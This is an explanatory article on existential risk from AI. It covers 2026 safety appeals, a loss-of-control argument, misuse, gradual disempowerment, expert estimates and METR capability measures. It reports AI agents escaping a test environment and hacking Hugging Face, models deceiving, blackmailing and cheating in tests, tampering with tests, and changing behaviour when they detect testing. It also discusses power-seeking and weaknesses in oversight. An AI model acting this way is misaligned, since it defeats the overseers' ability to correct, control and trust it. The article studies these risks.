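# Existential risk from AI: is development outrunning safety, and what could be done about it?

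## What is existential risk from AI, and who is warning about it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Mathematicians voiced versions of this worry in the 1950s, but for most of the time since, few people besides some philosophers and computer scientists paid it much attention. Concern began to spread more widely in 2023. It spread quickly in 2026 because many of the people who build the most advanced systems said publicly that they share it and that the technology is improving faster than they can make it safe.

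### What counts as existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper and later refined it. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that could bring the intelligent life that began on Earth to a premature end, or do "permanent and drastic" damage to its chances of developing well. The word "premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, and the philosopher Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that this doesn't affect anyone's decisions. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, names two of these alongside extinction: an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia in which civilisation continues but stays locked into a terrible form.

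People arguing about AI often conflate outcomes that this definition separates. The plainest of these is extinction. Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines automated factories and data centres multiplying until they cover the continents and crush humanity underneath. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reprints his comment.

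Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. If such systems ran the power grids, banks and armies of every large country, and nobody could ever again overrule them, people might live on for centuries with no say in what became of them. This would be existential because it would be permanent. When an AI system escapes its overseers for a few days, as some did in 2026, people can still regain control.

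A catastrophe can also be enormous and leave the long-run future intact. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, feared in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI programs could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People would rebuild, as they did after the Spanish flu and two world wars. Bostrom observes that those events barely show on a graph of world population.

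Bostrom draws the line so sharply because of an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit saw the larger gap between the two wars, since only the second wipes out every later generation. Most people see it between peace and the 99% war. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, each for about a century, Bostrom calculates that some 10^16 lives are at stake. His argument assumes that possible future people count as much as living ones, which many philosophers deny. But people can worry about AI without accepting that assumption. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose remarks appear in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that avoiding outcomes "that will kill a lot of people" was a more pressing motive.

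### How developers build these systems

The systems at issue are frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Capability means anything a system can do, intended or not.

To make such a model, developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers that begin as random values. They run text through it, much of it from the web, books and computer code, and have it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. Over trillions of predictions, the network learns a great deal of grammar, fact and technique. In the next stage, called post-training, developers give the model tasks, grade its attempts (using human raters, other models, or software that checks whether an answer works)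 and shift the numbers again to make attempts like the highly graded ones more likely. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability come increasingly from post-training.

No one programs the model's behaviour line by line. Engineers can look at every number in a finished model and still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. When it misbehaves, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct.

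All of this takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Compute is expensive and physical, so many schemes for limiting AI involve it.

A model by itself only returns text or images. An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools and given a goal. Ordinary software carries out each command the model produces and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. This loop can run for hours or days, and many agents can work together. An agent's mistake can therefore affect the world without a person acting on it, unlike a chatbot's bad answer.

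Alignment is whether an AI system pursues what its developers intend. Misalignment can arise in post-training, because graders reward what they can measure. If they reward an agent for passing a software test, for example, it may learn to tamper with the test. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that misalignment may stay hidden until the system becomes more capable or people give it more autonomy. Developers look for misalignment with evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, often before release.

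Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces stronger AI, which then does that research faster. Part of this is already happening. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Writing code to human plans is still some way short of choosing the plans. Researchers are alarmed by the prospect of AI doing both, because a hidden fault in one generation could shape the next before anyone noticed. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand the process to a system that isn't clearly aligned.

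"Superintelligence" now has two meanings. In the debate about extinction, it means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that frontier developers typically use it in roughly that way. In US government usage, it is also the official name for AI. President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, wrote that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. In December some agencies were still saying "AI". An American official who praises Super Intelligence may therefore have a chatbot in mind, rather than the superintelligence that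 campaigners want banned, which nobody has yet built.

### Warnings up to 2025

The British computer science pioneer Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people. Less than ten years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue objectives of their own and that people would not be able to stop them. Veiga (2026) describes both warnings in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the mechanism now called recursive self-improvement. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep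 it under control. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed Good's condition into a full argument and was read across the technology industry.

Large public appeals began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter whose signatories included the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They held that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, according to the text reproduced by Longterm Wiki. They called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then the best model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but no leading company paused.

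Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, Veiga reports, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed. The drafters kept it to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signatories, according to techyes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*. This worked, partly because the sentence didn't commit anyone to act. Amodei could sign it and still believe, as he later wrote, that a slowdown "made little sense back then", when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones.

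By contrast, the statement that the Future of Life Institute circulated in October 2025 demanded a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Its more than 1,000 signatories were an unusual mix, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and the musician will.i.am (Fortune, 2025). In a poll published alongside the statement, 64% of US adults agreed with the demand and 5% backed the status quo, though the institute commissioned the poll and so chose the questions.

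### The employees' letter of July 2026

In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, employees of the leading developers published another appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing capability gains, without necessarily stopping them, so that safety work can keep up.

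The signatories warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said that no company or country can easily slow down alone while its rivals continue, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to thezvi, Dean Ball, a signatory who works at OpenAI, expected that a paced industry would still move faster than today's, because the aim was to moderate a coming acceleration.

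SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. They are a small share of the workforce. A tally reprinted by thezvi, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. We therefore can't tell from the letter what the typical employee thinks, but it is better evidence about the companies' leaders. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and DeepMind's head of AI safety, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Altman did not sign, but said in an interview published the same day that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. Meta's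 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the whole outlook and was surprised to find the discussion "so filled with doom", Semafor reported.

Soares objected from the other side, writing that opening with the hope of a "dramatically better future" played down the danger of a technology that experts think might destroy civilisation. But the vagueness allowed people who disagreed about how bad things were to all sign.

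### September 2026

In the week of 7 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a long post on X. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 115 million views. The response of colleagues who stayed, reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), set it apart from earlier resignations. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and conceded that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

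In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before any shares vested, had meant giving up all equity in the company (though not in OpenAI). That fits badly with the view, common among critics of the AI companies, that such warnings are advertising because a product that might end the world must be powerful. In the same interview, Coxon reported seeing no compromise on safety at Anthropic, which limits what anyone can conclude from the resignation. Coxon worried about how a race would later affect safety there, and about models that can now tell when people are testing them.

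In an essay published at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, Amodei moved from preparing for a slowdown to calling for one: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He cited AI's growing part in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack, and proposed measures ranging from outside assessors inside each company to agreements between rival governments. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk, whose SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., with the reservation that "the details need working through". Berkowitz also writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but this overlooks the pause letter of 2023.

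Agreeing on a direction committed these men to little. Altman said development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), but no outsider could check whether such a promise was kept. The firmest commitment was that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established firms to get rules written in their own favour. The next day, Trump played down the need for federal checks but accepted that some regulation was necessary.

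The technical dispute was also unresolved. More than 100 independent experts advised on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which was completed before the summer's incidents. According to Veiga, the report concluded that current systems showed early signs of some of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and that the likelihood of this was "unusually ambiguous".

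Whether Amodei's alarm is justified therefore depends on whether safety work is falling behind capabilities, which people can partly measure. Sacks and others also argued that China will catch up if American companies slow down, and Amodei accepted that this limits how far democracies can slow on their own. So it matters whether fear of a catastrophe has ever restrained states from pursuing a technology they wanted. If companies and governments decide to act, they will have to determine which guardrails could work on systems much stronger than today's. A guardrail here is any limit on how people build or use AI, from a training method to a treaty.

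## How could AI cause an irreversible catastrophe, and how likely is it?

People who fear an AI catastrophe most often worry that a very capable system will pursue a goal nobody meant to give it, and that people won't be able to stop it. An obedient system could also cause a catastrophe if the person giving the orders wanted mass death or absolute power. Or governments and companies might gradually hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can't take them back, without any single decisive event.

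### The argument for loss of control

The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems come to surpass people at most tasks.
2. Training does not reliably give them the goals that developers intend.
3. Power and continued operation help with most goals, so the systems tend to seek both.
4. People fail to notice the problem, or to correct it, in time.
5. Nobody can undo the result.

Doubt about any one of these lowers the probability of the whole. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the six steps of a similar chain probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% by 2070, each conditional on the steps before it. They multiply to about 5%, though he later raised the total to more than 10%. The total is very sensitive to the inputs. Giving every step 90% produces a total of 53%, while giving every step 50% produces less than 2%. Much of the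 disagreement about AI risk comes from such differences accumulating over several steps.

**AI surpasses people.** *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI* (Amodei, 2026) describes the dangerous level of capability as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each model would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and could do anything a person can do through a computer, working alone for weeks if necessary. Its developer could run millions of copies, at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

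Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence isn't power. They argue that people owe their power to tools and institutions more than to their brains, and can choose how much of it to give to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki draw a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Besides capability, they consider how much a system does without approval, what it can reach, how long it keeps running and how well it copes with opponents. A brilliant model that only answers questions on an isolated computer scores low on most of these. But companies have a strong incentive to grant autonomy and access, because an agent that keeps asking permission is less useful. Agents can also gain access without the company's permission, as OpenAI's did when they entered Hugging Face's systems. And a system can be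 hard to control even if it doesn't outperform people at everything.

**Training goes wrong.** AI models have deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. Amodei thinks this already refutes some people's argument that a model has no more reason to turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner does, because developers train it to do as it's told. He compares training to growing something rather than building it.

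A better objection is that odd behaviour in a test doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal. Models learn from human writing, and Amodei reports that later training seems to select among humanlike characters, or "personas", more than it gives them a new goal. If developers can select a decent character, perhaps it will behave decently in situations they never tested. But Amodei also suggests that a model might act out the robot rebellions in the science fiction it has read, decide that humans deserve extermination for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game where it must defeat all the other players. Like other misalignment, such a fault could stay hidden until after release. The weaker premise that developers can't rule out a dangerous goal therefore still holds, but nobody knows how often such a goal would arise.

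**Power helps with most goals.** Researchers call this "instrumental convergence". A system meant to cure a disease, win a lawsuit or make paperclips will do better with more money and computers, and can't do any of these things once people have switched it off. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and its goal assigns each outcome a random value. Three times in four, the outcome it values most requires staying on. With a thousand outcomes, this rises to 999 times in a thousand. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result for idealised decision problems in 2021.

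However, real models don't have random goals or pursue them perfectly, and Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the theorem doesn't show that trained systems will seek power. Many pessimists believe that training on thousands of varied tasks will inevitably teach a model to grab power, because power helps with so many of them. Amodei thinks they have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. They assume that a model will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal, but he says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are far messier than that.

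He still thinks the danger is real. He argues that capable models will develop many strange behaviours, that some will persist, and that some of those will be destructive, whether or not anyone can predict which ones. This argument is harder to refute than the traditional one, partly because its prediction is less specific.

**People don't correct it in time.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system prone to catastrophic misreadings of its instructions would first misread them in small matters, and its owners would fix or abandon it. They add that companies can limit a system's permissions, monitor it and install fail-safes, which can work even if alignment has failed. Engineers make most dangerous machinery safe enough to use this way, but the approach works less well on a system that can recognise a test and change its behaviour, which was one of Coxon's worries.

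Speed is another difficulty. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the interval between important changes to AI systems with the time people need to assess each change and respond. If a developer upgrades its agents every two months and a proper review takes four, the safeguards will always be out of date, unless the developer waits. They call the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can control the "capability–control gap":

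G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

AI development and safety have no common scale, and safeguards can remain adequate for years even as the gap between the two widens. It is more useful to ask what a human overseer would need. By one account, this includes usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, the overseer's approval is a formality. Even an off switch may not be enough if copies of the system are running in many places, if a country depends on it, or if nobody realises that it should be shut down.

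**Nobody can undo it.** Humanity has recovered from every disaster so far. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, p_cat, from the chance Q_cat that people then avoid extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. The existential risk that runs through catastrophes is

p_cat × (1 − Q_cat)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% and the chance of recovering from one is 90%. The existential risk is then 2%. Halving the chance of catastrophe would reduce it to 1%, and so would raising the chance of recovery to 95%. Measures that could help survivors recover, such as stockpiles and isolated communities, can therefore matter as much as prevention.

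But unlike an earthquake or a virus, a misaligned system that had defeated its opponents would still have the same reasons to keep them from regaining control, so recovery might be far less likely than after a war. The formula also leaves out futures in which people lose control without a catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for those.

### Misuse

An AI system that obeys people is still dangerous if those people use it to do harm. Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of geniuses, and he likens an obedient version to "a country of mercenaries".

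Researchers worry most about an engineered pandemic, because a disease spreads by itself, so a small group could do enormous harm. Few people have ever had the skills to make one, and those who have them rarely want to. Researchers fear that AI will give those skills to people who already want to cause such harm.

How far it does so has to be measured. Researchers call the extra capability "uplift", and Sienicki and Sienicki explain that measuring it requires comparing people who work with AI to similar people who use ordinary sources. Someone who scores better on written questions may still fail in a laboratory, where technique and materials matter. AI can also help defenders, for example to spot an outbreak or design a vaccine, but better defences don't help much if they arrive years after the means of attack.

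Even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors, and most attackers want at least themselves to survive. So misuse of this kind seems much more likely to kill millions or billions of people than to kill everyone. Amodei also lists the risk that a ruler or company might use AI to gain decisive power over the rest of the world. This would be existential if the regime could make itself permanent. AI might help it do that, because a regime with automated police and soldiers wouldn't depend on the loyalty of human ones. Since this route doesn't require killing everyone, it is arguably the more plausible way for misuse to cause an existential catastrophe.

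### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researchers Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how a catastrophe could happen without any single AI system rebelling. It warns of several social systems "each individually moving away from human influence and control", in a line quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

Governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and companies need them as employees and customers. That need gives ordinary people leverage even where they have few formal rights. If AI systems do the work and the fighting, that leverage weakens. Each step in handing over these roles could be sensible. A bank that lets software decide who gets a loan may lend better, and a ministry that follows an AI system's advice may govern better. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could keep their formal authority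 throughout this handover but lose the ability to use it.

People have long delegated decisions to civil servants, doctors and autopilots, and they have generally kept the power to change the arrangement, so automation alone is little evidence of permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost every realistic way to reverse it. Competition could remove some of these ways, because a country that returned decisions to slower humans might lose to one that didn't. Dependence could remove others, if nobody remained who knew how to run the hospitals or the electricity grid. Of the routes to catastrophe, this is the hardest to test, because its early stages would look much like ordinary progress.

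### What each route needs to reach everyone

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that people who predict extinction explain each step that would lead to it. An AI system or its user would have to do something harmful, the harm would have to spread, attempts to stop it would have to fail, and the survivors would have to be unable to recover. Evidence that one of these steps would happen isn't evidence that the next one would.

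| Route | What has to happen | What could stop it | Permanent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A capable system with a bad goal gains enough access to act and evades or defeats its overseers | Early detection, restricted access, human resistance | Extinction or disempowerment |
| Engineered pandemic | An attacker obtains the skills and materials, and the disease outruns every response | Laboratory difficulties, vaccines, isolated populations | Collapse, or less probably extinction |
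| Seizure of power | A ruler or company gains a decisive lead and makes it last | Rivals, divided loyalties, revolt | Disempowerment of nearly everyone |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions delegate until people lose every practical way to reverse it | Laws and institutions that keep decisions reversible | Disempowerment |

These routes can also combine. If hospitals, banks and power companies all use the same model, one flaw could disable them all at once. A communications failure could then slow the response to an epidemic. A military crisis could also become more dangerous if automated analysis leaves leaders less time to check a warning. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for any of these scenarios.

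### The sceptics

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will change the world at the pace of earlier general technologies such as electricity. Inventing something takes much less time than reorganising hospitals, courts and factories to use it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They conclude that society would have decades to adapt and should concentrate on resilience.

The events of 2026 support part of this argument. Models have advanced extremely quickly, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the large effects on employment and economic output that some people feared have not appeared. The argument is much less reassuring about the AI companies themselves, which adopt their own products immediately. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so the attack did not depend on wider adoption.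 Recursive self-improvement would also begin in a handful of data centres.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, tried to work out how AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate heating of the climate. They judged extinction by nuclear war very unlikely with today's arsenals. They could not rule out the other two, but thought both would be immensely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave some 800,000 people. To cause extinction, an AI system would need to have that objective, gain control of important physical systems, deceive people while it prepared, and keep itself running once the people maintaining it were dead.

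This is the best reason to think that extinction is harder to cause than many warnings imply. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can break into computer systems, but not that they could run power stations and chip factories without people. The difficulty applies mainly to extinction, though, because a system that kept people alive and subordinate could have them do the maintenance.

Other critics object to the focus on existential risk itself. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow very rich. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar complaint about the neglect of discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The events of summer 2026 have not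 changed Lennard's mind, as she published her essay two days after Amodei called for a slowdown.

AI's present harms may deserve priority even if the risk of catastrophe is real, but experiments have found little support for the claim that warnings about catastrophe distract people from those harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments did not measure effects on legislators' time or research budgets, where the competition may be sharper.

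### What surveys and individuals say

The best-known survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published in leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, debated one another for months. The two groups disagreed about as much at the end as they had at the start.

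Newer surveys tend to cover something other than the probability of extinction, or to sample different people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveys the audience at a Harvard event. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of American adults.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
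| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same | Median 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Future AI advances causing extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 1,770 US adults, reported by SmarterArticles | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% said somewhat or very likely |
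| Harvard audience, before the event | Published 2026 | Adapted from the researchers' question | Median between 40% and 60% |

*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported a September 2026 US poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This is an opinion about policy, which a researcher could reasonably hold whether they put the risk at 2% or at 50%.

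Some researchers at AI companies have given their own estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports his estimate as 10% within the next decade. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

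*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects older estimates, which range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It lists Amodei's estimate as 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him describing this as the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters from which people recover.

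### How much the numbers are worth

Lists like this make the estimates look more comparable than they are. This one includes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, which he gave in a 2023 post as the probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future, by any means, within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, appears at 10–20% in this list and at 50% in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Hinton has explained that the higher number is his personal view and the lower one makes allowance for colleagues who disagree.

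Survey estimates vary with the wording of the question, even when researchers define the outcome carefully. Grace and colleagues asked some participants about extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances, and others about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, although the second outcome is a subset of the first and so can't be more probable. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 38% came from a question that told respondents to assume AI could outperform humans at every task, so it is not an unconditional forecast.

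The results also depend on who answers. People who attend an evening event about AI and extinction are probably worried already, which helps explain the Harvard audience's numbers. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected Nanda's testimony for a project intended to warn the public, so colleagues who think the risk negligible were unlikely to take part. Grace and colleagues did more to avoid this bias by paying participants and revealing little about the subject beforehand, though only about 15% of the researchers they contacted responded. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

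Expertise in building AI may not be the right expertise for judging this risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) presents a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned tended to know the least about such ideas. This could be because the arguments persuade people who learn them or because worried people seek them out, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

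The main problem is that nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain hundreds of times can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because extinction hasn't happened and nobody would be left to check if it did. A precise figure such as 0.38% therefore reflects what a group of thoughtful people believed after discussion, but it isn't much evidence of how often they would be right.

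Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd scored predictions against 18 months of developments and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, found by its AI agents. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

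Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were close on several benchmarks. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. But the median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters were also right that the economy would stay much the same.

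Todd's findings weaken the case for relying on the tournament's lowest numbers. A superforecaster who doubted in 2022 that very capable AI would arrive soon had a reason to think extinction by 2100 unlikely, but that reason has since become much weaker. Superforecasters now seem to expect capable AI sooner. In a 2026 survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AI reliably completing software tasks that take an expert eight hours was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median.

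But people who misjudged the speed of progress may still be right about its consequences. The institute compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with what had happened by 2025, and found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy and how high they rated existential risk. Faster progress makes it more likely that AI will surpass people soon, and leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. But we can't infer from the pace of progress what goals a capable system would have, or whether it would seek power. Experiments on real models are better evidence on those questions than any survey.

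## How fast are AI capabilities advancing?

AI capabilities are advancing quickly by most measures, but test scores, usefulness at work and the power to do harm don't advance together. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the staff of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. But a model that would make a poor employee can still be dangerous. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework.

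### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known measure of the pace is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself usually takes much less time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, which in simplified form is

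P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

The horizon is much shorter if the user needs more reliability. In spring 2026, METR put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two figures imply a β of about 2/3. If the same curve held at 99%, the horizon would be about 44 seconds. That figure is only a rough extrapolation, since METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. Still, it suggests how a model can have a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and still fail at short ones.

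In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little under fourfold a year from 2019 to 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too low.

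METR has had trouble finding tasks long enough to test the latest models. In January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model passes nearly every task, the collection gives little indication of how much more it could do. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, so the figure of a working week is better supported than it would have been in spring.

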